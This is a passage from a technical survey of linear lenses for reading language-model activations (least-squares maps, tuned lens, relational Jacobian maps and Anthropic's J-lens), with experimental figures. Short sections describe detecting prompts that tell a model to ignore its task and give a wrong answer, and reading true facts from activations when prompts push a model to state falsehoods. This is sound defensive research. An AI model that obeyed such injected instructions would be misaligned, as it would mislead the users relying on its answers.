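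The tuned lens needs gradient descent and a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Yom Din and colleagues instead use least squares, which has a formula for its solution, and they note that their method therefore takes much less computation.

### Least-squares maps between layers

Yom Din and colleagues took 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia, picked a random position in each and recorded the activation there at every layer. For each pair of layers $\ell < \ell'$, they found the matrix that minimises

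$$\sum_s \lVert A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)} \rVert^2$$

with no constant term. A map to the final layer, followed by the unembedding, makes a lens.

In the early layers of a 48-layer GPT-2, this lens's top token matched the model's final choice in 28 to 45% of cases and was among the model's top ten in 62 to 82%. Up to layer 44, the lens's rate of agreement with the final choice was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's. These scores would probably rise with more data, since 9,000 examples are not many for estimating 1,600 coefficients per output coordinate.

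The improvement was even larger in BERT, which fills in blanks in text. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", followed by a blank, the full model's top five guesses were all months. Halfway through the layers, the least-squares map's top five were the years 2006 to 2010, while the logit lens gave words such as "cyclist" and "emergencies". Across 50 sentences and all layers, 85.4% of the map's top five tokens fitted the grammar, compared with 52.8% for the logit lens.

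The maps depend somewhat on the text used to fit them. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted maps to Wikipedia and tested them on news, or the reverse, GPT-2's accuracy fell by 5.5% to 8%, while BERT's hardly changed.

These maps can be used for early exit, which saves computation by stopping the model once an intermediate layer's prediction is confident enough. In a 24-layer GPT-2, early exit with the least-squares map saved 3.3 layers on average while keeping 95% agreement with the full model, compared with 1.4 layers for the logit lens. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) limits the rank of the map's matrix to 1% of the activation's length, which reduces the number of parameters by a factor of 50.

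Yom Din and colleagues also replaced single components of each layer with linear maps. Replacing attention, the only component that moves information between positions, did less damage than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation. They speculate that attention has often moved most of this information in the early layers.

### Whether the network uses the same directions

A lens could predict well by using features of the activation that the network ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal most changes the tuned lens's output, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the activation's component along it to its average value. Then they removed the same directions from the model's activation and ran the remaining layers.

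When directions were removed from activations at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. None of the directions tested mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. Another test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the part of an activation along the ten most important directions with the corresponding part from a different text. The lens's probabilities and the model's tended to shift in similar ways, more so in later layers. The match was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

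This is good evidence that the most important directions for the lens are also important for the network. But the correlation compares only the sizes of the effects, and a direction can have a large effect on the lens and the network for different reasons.

The training also leaves much of the matrix undetermined. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) trained lenses for GPT-2 Small in which $A_\ell$ was the identity plus a matrix of rank 64. At the final layer, their KL loss was within 7% of that of an unrestricted tuned lens. But cutting the unrestricted lens's correction down to rank 64 raised its loss by 54%, so that correction was not close to rank 64. Very different matrices can evidently predict almost equally well. This is harmless if the lens is used only for predictions, but the rows of $W_U A_\ell$ are also its directions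 for individual tokens, and there is less reason to trust them for steering.

### What the lens is good for

The tuned lens is trained to predict the network's output, so it can use anything in the activation that helps, whether or not the network uses it. This makes it vulnerable to the omitted-variable bias described earlier. Its loss is also higher when it shows an intermediate step instead of the output, such as "spider" instead of "eight" in the example of the animal that spins webs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that the learned maps may hide intermediate computation for this reason, and Gurnee and colleagues found in 2026 that the tuned lens does skip ahead to the output.

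This is no problem for early exit, where only the prediction matters, or for following a prediction through the layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses tuned lenses to measure how well models would do on 19 tasks if they stopped at each layer, but cautions that the scores do not show which layers are causally important. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trains lenses on Indian languages to study how predictions form in those languages.

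*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the lens to argue that models begin with guesses and refine them later. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final choices. Later layers overturned about 80% of these early guesses.

I'd be careful about calling these predictions the model's guesses, because they may come from the lens. If activations contained no useful information, a tuned lens would still learn to predict common tokens, since it could do no better. The result does show that early activations contain little information about the next token.

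Another of Gupta and colleagues' findings has better support because they also checked it without the lens. On multiple-choice questions, the lens showed the permitted answers rising to the top of its predictions in roughly the first half of the layers, and the choice between them coming later. To check this, they copied activations from a sentiment task, where the answers were "positive" and "negative", into a run on questions with answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied early activations, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied later ones. The switch came at about the layer the lens had indicated.

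Tuned lenses can also help detect unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B questions from nine tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore the task and print a wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each possible answer at every layer and trained standard outlier detectors only on the prompts without the instruction. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random prompt with the instruction as more unusual than a random prompt without it, so 0.5 is chance. Detectors using the tuned lens scored 0.98 or higher on five tasks and generally did better than those using the logit lens.

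However, a simpler method did about as well overall. It measured how far a middle-layer activation was from the normal ones, without turning the activation into a prediction. It scored 1.00 on a task about the timing of events, compared with 0.74 for the tuned lens, which was clearly better on only one task. Pettyjohn and colleagues later repeated the lens experiment with models of up to 70 billion parameters and averaged 0.997 on the original five easy tasks.

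The tuned lens does poorly where the model's final prediction is a poor indicator of what the activation represents. *LatentLens* (2026) reports results for tuned lenses trained at the image positions of models that take both images and text. Compared with the logit lens, these tuned lenses increased the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one model and reduced it in three others. This is probably because such models usually aren't trained to predict the next token at image positions, so the final distribution there means little.

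### Cost on larger models

A tuned lens has about $d^2$ parameters per layer, where $d$ is the length of an activation. For the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B that comes to 5.4 billion, and Pettyjohn and colleagues could not train the full lenses on their hardware. They instead limited the corrections to rank 64 and trained 482 lenses, which covered six places in each layer and together had 509 million parameters. Training took a total of about 360 machine-hours across 24 machines with four A100 GPUs each. The same method took about 20 machine-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

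They also saved memory by computing the loss exactly for the most likely tokens and estimating the rest from a random sample. The choice of training text seems to matter little, because switching to a different collection made almost no difference to the loss in a preliminary test.

### Steering with a learned map

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues tested whether lenses can be used to control a model and not only to read it. They compared the logit and tuned lenses with three other methods: linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled activations; steering vectors, which are average differences between activations with and without a concept; and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split each activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

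To steer with a lens, they raised one token's score and converted the new scores back into an activation with a pseudoinverse. Write $M$ for the lens's whole matrix, $W_U A_\ell$, and $m_i$ for the row belonging to token $i$. Leaving aside normalisation and the constant, raising the score by $\delta$ changes the activation to

$$h' = h + \delta\,(M^\top M)^{-1} m_i$$

if $M^\top M$ is invertible. This change comes as close as possible, in squared error, to raising one score and leaving all the others alone. In practice they used a low-rank version of the pseudoinverse, because the full one is numerically unstable.

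The experiments covered ten topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, using 210 open-ended prompts and four models. An intervention counted as successful if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the output. For changes of the same relative size, the logit lens and tuned lens generally succeeded more often than probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60% while keeping the text almost as coherent as normal. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

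The test suited lenses because each topic was a word or phrase in the vocabulary and success meant producing it. Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens to make the model write in French, because they had no suitable token. The two lenses also gave very similar intervention directions, so the learned matrix made little difference there.

The probes classified every training and test example correctly, but steering the model with them took much larger changes to the activations. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to accidental correlations in the examples. The lenses' steering directions were nearly at right angles to those from sparse autoencoders, even when both methods worked, so more than one direction can make a model mention coffee.

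To study where to intervene, Pettyjohn and colleagues used lenses to find toxic content at six types of location within the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, then subtracted a toxicity direction at each. Subtracting it from the MLP outputs reduced toxic text the most, even though the lenses detected the least toxicity there. Subtracting it from the MLP inputs, where the lenses detected a lot, made the text more toxic. Across the six types, the amount of toxicity detected and the reduction in toxic text had a rank correlation of −0.43, which could easily be chance with only six points.

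## Decoding factual relations with a Jacobian

Training a tuned lens takes millions of tokens. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) instead computed Jacobians and got useful maps from eight examples each. Each map covers a single relation, such as "plays the instrument". It takes the model's vector for a subject, such as Miles Davis, to the model's vector for the answer, or object, here "trumpet".

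### From subject to object

The subject vector $s$ is the activation at the last token of the subject's name, at some intermediate layer. The object vector $o$ is the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Write $F(s, c)$ for the function that the layers in between compute, where $c$ is the rest of the prompt. Near one example subject $s_i$, with Jacobian $J_i$,

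$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_i, c_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

Collecting the terms that contain $s$ and averaging over $n$ examples gives a matrix and an offset:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

LRE stands for linear relational embedding, a name Paccanaro and Hinton used in 2001 for a model that learned a matrix for each relation. The number $\beta$ corrects the size of $W$.

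Hernandez and colleagues used $n = 8$ examples. Each example's prompt began with the other seven facts, which made the model more likely to give the right kind of answer. They collected 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts: 26 factual, 8 about common sense (such as the colour of a fruit), 6 linguistic (such as the past tense of a verb) and 7 about biases (such as the gender a model associates with an occupation). They ran most experiments on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and repeated some on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. They tested only on facts that the model got right.

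A map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which its top token matches the model's. In GPT-J it averaged 0.59 and was above 0.6 for almost half of the relations. In all four categories, the Jacobian map beat every alternative: leaving the subject vector unchanged, as the logit lens does; adding a fixed vector, the average of $o - s$; fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples; and applying the Jacobian method to the subject's initial embedding. With $\beta = 0$, which gives the same output for every subject, faithfulness was 0.17.

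### The scaling factor

With $\beta = 1$, the map is a plain average of first-order approximations, and its faithfulness in GPT-J averages 0.43. Average faithfulness rises to 0.59 at $\beta = 2.25$, the value Hernandez and colleagues chose for every relation, and falls to 0.52 at $\beta = 5$.

They also measured how much $W$ underestimates the change in the output between pairs of subjects. For athletes' sports, the actual change was 2.5 times as large as the change $W$ predicts in the same direction, and for capital cities it was 4.2 times as large.

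Their explanation is layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network, so a Jacobian can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. This is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose a function only rescales its input to length 1. For two inputs of equal length at an angle $\varphi$, the Jacobian at either one underestimates the change between them by a factor of $1/\cos^2(\varphi/2)$. At 60 degrees the factor is only 1.33, and a factor of 2.5 requires an angle of about 102 degrees. A network normalises many times and the effects could compound, but the vectors for two athletes are unlikely to be that far apart.

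Saturation could explain the rest. Somewhere between the vectors for Miles Davis and Cat Stevens, the model's answer has to change from "trumpet" to "guitar". If the function is shallow at both vectors and steep between them, like the curve $\tanh(10h)$ earlier, the Jacobians at those vectors don't reflect the steep part. The Jacobian averaged along the line between the two vectors would give the change exactly.

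The Jacobian also holds the other positions fixed. When the subject of a real prompt changes, the vectors at both "Miles" and "Davis" change, and later positions may already have copied information from both. A larger $\beta$ may partly compensate for omitting these other changes.

The measured ratios probably exaggerate the problem, though. If the true change is the part that $W$ predicts plus an equally large part at right angles to it, the measured ratio is 2 even though $W$ has the right slope. The improvement in faithfulness is better evidence that the slope was too small.

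Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why the size of $W$ affects which token comes first. They write the map as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[F(s_i, c_i) + \beta J_i(s - s_i)\big]$$

The first term is the average output for the example subjects, so it doesn't depend on the new subject. If the second term is too small, the map gives much the same answer for every subject. Raising $\beta$ makes the outputs differ more between subjects. The original formula differs slightly because it keeps $b$ fixed, so raising $\beta$ also shifts the prediction for an average subject.

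The best value of $\beta$ varies a lot. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, needed $\beta = 7$ for a different set of relations in the same GPT-J. A first-order approximation at the subjects therefore gives a useful direction for the change from one subject to another, but not a reliable size. A regression with enough data would measure the whole change and wouldn't need $\beta$. Tuning $\beta$ in effect adds a one-parameter regression to the Jacobian.

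### What the offset does

Xia and Kalita tested whether the map needs its offset. They adapted a set of word analogies to GPT-J and compared $\beta W s + b$ with $Ws$ alone. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, $Ws$ was faithful 90% of the time and the full map 95%. On the other relations, which concern meanings and facts, $Ws$ was faithful 40% of the time and the full map 61%. Adding a fixed vector without the matrix failed on word forms.

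They suggest that the model encodes some word forms by a linear map with no offset. The small gap between the results with and without the offset is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the model normalises the vector before the unembedding, so only its direction matters. With $\beta = 7$, the full map has the same direction as $Ws + b/7$, so the offset already had little weight. Even so, removing it hurt the other relations far more.

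The pattern was similar in Llama-7b and in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, $Ws$ scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the colours of things, $Ws$ scored 19% and the full map 70%.

One function of the offset seems to be selecting the kind of answer. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B could name both. The map for capitals got 12 right. When they kept its offset but replaced $\beta W s$ with the same term from the map for largest cities, it still produced 12 capitals. The offset alone produced none. The reverse swap was less successful, producing 8 largest cities instead of 12.

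*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) also found that related relations can share maps. The researchers trained maps on known facts instead of computing Jacobians, then applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. The three maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic worked about equally well on one another's subjects, with scores around 0.65. The paper concludes that such maps mostly extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and are not specific to one relation.

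### Why eight examples are enough

A GPT-J activation has 4,096 numbers, so $W$ has more than 16 million entries. For each number in the output, a regression on eight examples has to find 4,096 coefficients and a constant from only eight equations.

Suppose, for instance, that $y = 3h_1 + 5h_2$ and the only example is $h = (1, 1)$ with $y = 8$. The coefficients $(8, 0)$, $(4, 4)$ and $(0, 8)$ all fit this example as well as $(3, 5)$ does, so regression can't determine the correct coefficients. The derivatives of $y$ at that point are 3 and 5, which are the correct coefficients.

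With eight examples and a constant term, the usual regression solution is the matrix with the smallest norm that fits them. Its rank is at most 7, because eight points differ from one another in at most seven independent directions. If a new subject differs from the examples in any other direction, that difference has no effect on the map's output. A Jacobian gives the output's response to a change in every direction, including those in which the examples do not vary.

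Computing a full Jacobian takes about one pass through the network for each of the 4,096 coordinates. Rohweder and colleagues avoid this by directly computing the product of the Jacobian and a given vector, which takes only a few passes.

Hernandez and colleagues found that for most relations the scores stopped improving much after five examples. Averaging over more examples would reduce the effect of random variation between Jacobians, but not the shortfall that $\beta$ corrects. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that prompts the model answered wrongly worked just as well for estimating $W$ as those it answered correctly.

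The eight-example comparison is weak evidence of how well regression works with plenty of data. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map on thousands of examples and used five for the Jacobian map. They took four collections of 8,000 to 10,000 sentences and tested whether a linear map from a sentence's vector could reproduce the model's answer to a question about the sentence's tense, language, truth or subjectivity. The trained map minimised the KL divergence from the model's answers, as the tuned lens does.

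In Gemma-2-2B, the trained map matched the model's answers about tense with an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and the Jacobian map scored 0.48. On truth, the trained map scored 0.90 and the Jacobian map scored 0.92. Truth was the only question on which the Jacobian map came close to the trained map in either of the two models tested.

The test somewhat disadvantaged the Jacobian method. The two methods used different prompts, and in four of the eight cases the best $\beta$ was 5, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have worked better. A trained map, like the tuned lens, can also use information that the model doesn't use. Still, training looks like the better choice for prediction when thousands of examples are available.

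Factual relations often have few examples to learn from, and some in the 2023 dataset have only about 20 facts. The Jacobian maps that Christ and colleagues built from eight examples averaged 0.41 when scored against the true answers. Their trained maps did much better on the facts used in training, but averaged 0.42 on unseen facts from an enlarged set of 79 relations, where always guessing the most common answer scored 0.30.

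### Editing the subject

A faithful map could still rely on information that the model ignores. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the object vector $o'$ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and looked for a change to the subject vector that would turn $o$ into $o'$. If the map were exact, the answer would be

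$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{\beta}\,W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

A matrix stretches different directions by different amounts, called its singular values, and its inverse divides by them. An error of 0.1 in $o' - o$ becomes a change of 0.01 along a direction with singular value 10, but a change of 10 along one with singular value 0.01. The directions that least affect the output therefore dominate the edit. To prevent this, Hernandez and colleagues kept only the largest 17 to 243 singular values, depending on the relation. Keeping more helped at first, but beyond about 256 the edits got worse, while faithfulness stayed the same. Chanin and colleagues later used inverted maps of this kind to build classifiers and steering vectors.

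They also had to drop the factor $1/\beta$, because it made the edits too weak. This is odd if $\beta$ only corrects the slope of $W$, since a steeper slope should call for a smaller edit. One possible reason is saturation, where the model's answer hardly changes near the original subject, so an edit has to be large to have any effect. The truncated inverse also leaves out part of the edit.

Causality is the share of edits after which the model's top prediction is the new object's first token. It averaged 0.81 in GPT-J, and for selected relations the edit worked about as well as replacing the whole subject vector with the other subject's. Inserting $o'$ itself or the new answer's unembedding row gave different results, so the edit did not simply write the answer into the subject's position. The edited text stayed fluent. For example, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live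 with his band."

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Sport of an athlete | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Instrument of a musician | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Country of a landmark | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Father of a person | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
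| Chief executive of a company | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Causality is higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation. Editing is an easier test in some ways, because the offset cancels in $o' - o$ and the edit starts from a correct object vector. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximise causality. When they chose the layer and rank to maximise faithfulness instead, the correlation between faithfulness and causality across relations fell from 0.84 to 0.74.

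### Reading facts the model does not output

Hernandez and colleagues also use these maps as an "attribute lens". Applying a relation's map to an activation and then applying the unembedding gives a ranked list of answers for that relation, whereas the tuned lens predicts the next token.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tests the attribute lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood. Some prompts contained the sentence "The capital of England is Oslo" twice and then began it a third time. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time, but the attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer 54% of the time. For prompts that contained the false sentence once and an instruction to repeat it exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%. The subject vector evidently still contained the fact. To use the attribute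 lens, the user has to know which relation to look for. The later Jacobian lens removes this requirement by averaging over general text.

### Which relations fail

The linear maps failed on some relations for which the model's own answers were often right. GPT-J predicted the correct chief executives for dozens of companies, but no linear method reproduced its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues note that the worst relations have names of people or companies as answers, and suggest that there are too many possible answers for a linear encoding at one layer. The number of answers can't fully explain the differences between relations, because past tenses have 76 different answers in the data and a faithfulness of 0.95, while the country of a landmark has 91 and a faithfulness of 0.36.

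How well a map works also seems to depend on how often the model has seen the facts. For 25 factual relations, Merullo and colleagues counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared together in the training text. In the OLMo models, a relation's average count correlated with causality at 0.82. Causality averaged above 0.9 once the count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. The OLMo models have public intermediate versions, and in these, relations with high enough counts had good maps even early in training.

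Rohweder and colleagues predicted faithfulness without using the relation. They computed Jacobians with the prompt "[subject] is known for" on other subjects of the same type, such as other countries, and applied them to the difference between a subject's vector and the vectors of those other subjects. This gives a ranked list of tokens that the model associates with the subject. They then found the rank of the model's answer for each relation in this list. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, relations whose answers typically ranked nearer the top tended to have higher faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.74. They take this as evidence that a relation is linearly decodable largely when the subject's vector is already associated with the answer.

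For fathers, mothers and chief executives, the method's rankings predicted much higher faithfulness than the maps achieved. For a name's gender, they predicted lower faithfulness than the maps achieved, probably because a map can do well on gender by choosing between two answers. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, and in three of the seven models the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better, though only barely in one. The link between faithfulness and what the subject vector contains therefore looks fairly solid, but a Jacobian is not always the best way to measure it.

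Some failures come from the data. Most of the experiments check only the first token of an answer, and 29 of the 69 universities in the dataset begin with "University", so a map can score well on these without identifying the right university. In other cases the model seems to represent the wrong person. For the actor Barry Sobel, Rohweder and colleagues' lens gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" among its top five tokens, which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

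## The Jacobian lens compared with the tuned lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages Jacobians over ordinary text instead of over examples of one relation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it with the logit lens and the tuned lens in its appendices. The J-lens was the best of the three at revealing intermediate concepts and at changing the model's answers, but the worst at predicting the next token.

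### How the Jacobian lens works

A small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. It therefore shifts the final-layer vector at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. Each of these shifts has its own Jacobian. Write $K_p(t, t')$ for the one that links positions $t$ and $t'$ in prompt $p$. The J-lens uses the mean of these matrices:

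$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\;t,\;t'\ge t}\; K_p(t, t')$$

The average runs over source positions $t$, target positions $t'$ and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text like the model's pretraining data. Each prompt has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B the Jacobians for these 128 pairs tend to be large, especially in later layers, so the pairs affect the average more than their number suggests.

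Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. In the text about the animal that spins webs, pushing the activation towards "spider" might make "eight" more likely. This would not happen in most other texts, so averaging removes most of the effect.

The readout is the logit lens with $J_\ell$ inserted before the normalisation, and no constant term:

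$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$, one for each token, are called J-lens vectors.

Computing $J_\ell$ relies on backpropagation, the standard method for finding derivatives in a neural network. One backward pass starts from a single output number and finds its derivative with respect to every earlier number in the network. The algorithm uses this as follows:

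1. Run the model on a prompt and store the activations at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate of the target vector, add it up over all positions, and backpropagate from the sum.
3. At each layer, average the resulting derivatives over source positions. This gives one row of the matrix for that prompt.
4. Repeat for every coordinate, then average the matrices over prompts.

Adding up the positions in step 2 is safe because an activation cannot affect earlier positions, so the derivatives at those positions are zero. A model whose activations have 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, but each pass computes the derivatives for all layers at once.

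The published code differs from the formula in small ways. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the code sums over target positions instead of averaging. For prompts of equal length, this gives every pair of source and target positions equal weight, apart from an overall factor that the normalisation removes. The code also skips the first 16 source positions, which have unusual activations and attract a lot of attention regardless of their content.

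The code takes derivatives of the second-to-last layer, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. It is easy to use the wrong layer without noticing. According to the notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of public lenses, using the activation entering a layer instead of the one leaving it gives a matrix with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the correct one. This matrix is the lens for the neighbouring layer, but the difference is small enough to be mistaken for noise.

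The J-lens vectors can also exchange one concept for another. Let $v_s$ be the vector for the concept to remove and $v_t$ the vector for its replacement. The method finds the combination $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ closest to the activation, then exchanges the two coefficients:

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

If the activation contains 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby", the swap subtracts 4 units of "soccer" and adds 4 of "rugby". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer" before this swap and "Rugby" after it. They repeated the test across fourteen categories, swapping in items that had been outside the model's top ten answers. The swap moved the new item into the top five in 88% of trials.

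### Recovering intermediate concepts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts: multi-step ("multihop") questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry and typos. For each prompt, they knew which concept the model should have to work out along the way. The concept appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, and its name was a single token. They also chose one position in each prompt where they would look for it.

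A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts it recovers. Gurnee and colleagues scored each lens by the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of $k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Because of the logarithm, moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1.

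The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multihop questions and associations, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. The chosen position in those two sets comes just before a full stop or a new line, so the next token carries no information about the concept.

One multihop prompt shows the difference. The model has to identify Mars to get the answer, "red". The J-lens's top token is "color" in the early middle layers, then "Mars", and later "red". Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. The logit lens also gives "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 its top tokens are fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appears further down its list at some layers,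 but never at the top.

The tuned lens's early answer, "red", is correct, but the model may not have computed it by layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens detects early signs of what kind of token will come next and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. Since "red" is a common colour, it could be a guess. Matched questions about planets of different colours would help distinguish a guess from a real readout.

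On some other prompts, the logit lens does nearly as well as the J-lens. For an arithmetic problem, both gave "nine" and then "seven", the intermediate result and the answer, but only the J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers before those. On a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, the logit lens gave mostly noise throughout, while the J-lens gave a series of relevant concepts.

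The scoring counts a concept as recovered if it appears at any layer. This helps the logit lens, because many intermediate concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens works. The scores may therefore understate how much the J-lens helps in the middle layers.

### Changing answers and predicting tokens

A lens can show the right word even if the model doesn't use the lens's direction for that word. To test whether the model uses each lens's direction for the intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues removed that direction from the activations and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On the multihop questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

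This test somewhat favours the J-lens. Its vectors come from derivatives of the model's later activations, so they tend to lie along directions that have a large effect on the output. Even for an unrelated word, removing the J-lens vector might do more damage than removing the logit-lens vector.

Swapping is a more specific test, because the output has to change to one particular answer. A swap that replaces "Mars" with another planet succeeds only if the model's top answer becomes that planet's colour. A vector that only made the model say the planet's name would fail. In three models of different sizes, J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other two lenses.

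The ranking is very different for next-token prediction. The tuned lens predicts the model's output best at every layer, as expected from its training. The J-lens does worst, with a higher KL divergence from the model's output than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength because they built the J-lens for another purpose, but the J-lens would be a poor choice for early exit.

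### Where the three lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another by measuring how closely two lenses' vectors for the same token point in the same direction, and how often the lenses give the same top token on ordinary text.

| Depth | J-lens and logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Vectors nearly at right angles, different readouts | Vectors close to the logit lens's, different readouts |
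| 38–58 | Vectors become more alike, top tokens still rarely match | Vectors become more like the J-lens's |
| 62–92 | Readouts become more alike | Readouts differ from both others |
| Last few layers | Almost the same | Almost the same as both others |

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's, yet the two lenses give different readouts, almost entirely because of the tuned lens's constant term. When Gurnee and colleagues removed this term, the KL divergence between the two lenses fell to nearly zero. The tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity at these depths, and the tuned lens predicts better because it adds the same vector to every activation. This supports the earlier suspicion that the common tokens Gupta and colleagues saw in early layers come from the lens.

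A linear map may still have something to find there. The tuned lens's matrix starts training at the identity, and it may have stayed at the identity because training ended too soon or because the constant term had already provided most of the easy improvements. Yom Din and colleagues' least-squares maps have no constant term, and they did much better than the logit lens in early layers of GPT-2. However, a matrix can have the same effect as a constant term if some combination of the activation's coordinates is nearly the same in every text.

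The J-lens does not give useful readouts in the first third either. Its vectors there occupy only a small part of the space, so they point in very different directions from those of the other two lenses. The J-lens becomes more useful than the logit lens between about layers 38 and 58, where it starts to recover intermediate concepts and the logit lens mostly does not. The cosine similarity between the two lenses' vectors rises from near zero to about 0.7 over these layers, but the remaining difference still changes the top token in most cases.

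### Nanda's explanation

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the work publicly. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, gives two reasons why Jacobians should work better than linear regression.

One reason is that regression relies on correlations. If the model is thinking about basketball, regression predicts the final layer from everything that usually accompanies basketball and everything later layers are likely to compute from it. This is a drawback for reading an activation, because "we want the raw contents of the residual stream right now". The other reason is that a Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal increase in the concept. Nanda argues that such a small change does not trigger the further processing that a strong thought of basketball would, so the output simply reflects what the activation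 contains.

The earlier example $y = h + 2c$ supports the argument about correlation because half of the regression slope on $h$ came from $c$, the activations at other positions.

But if "basketball" and "Chicago" are both in the same activation and the output depends linearly on both, a regression on the whole activation can in principle separate their effects, even if they often occur together. It needs enough texts in which one appears without the other. Nanda's argument therefore applies to information outside the lens's input, such as activations at other positions, and to nonlinear effects.

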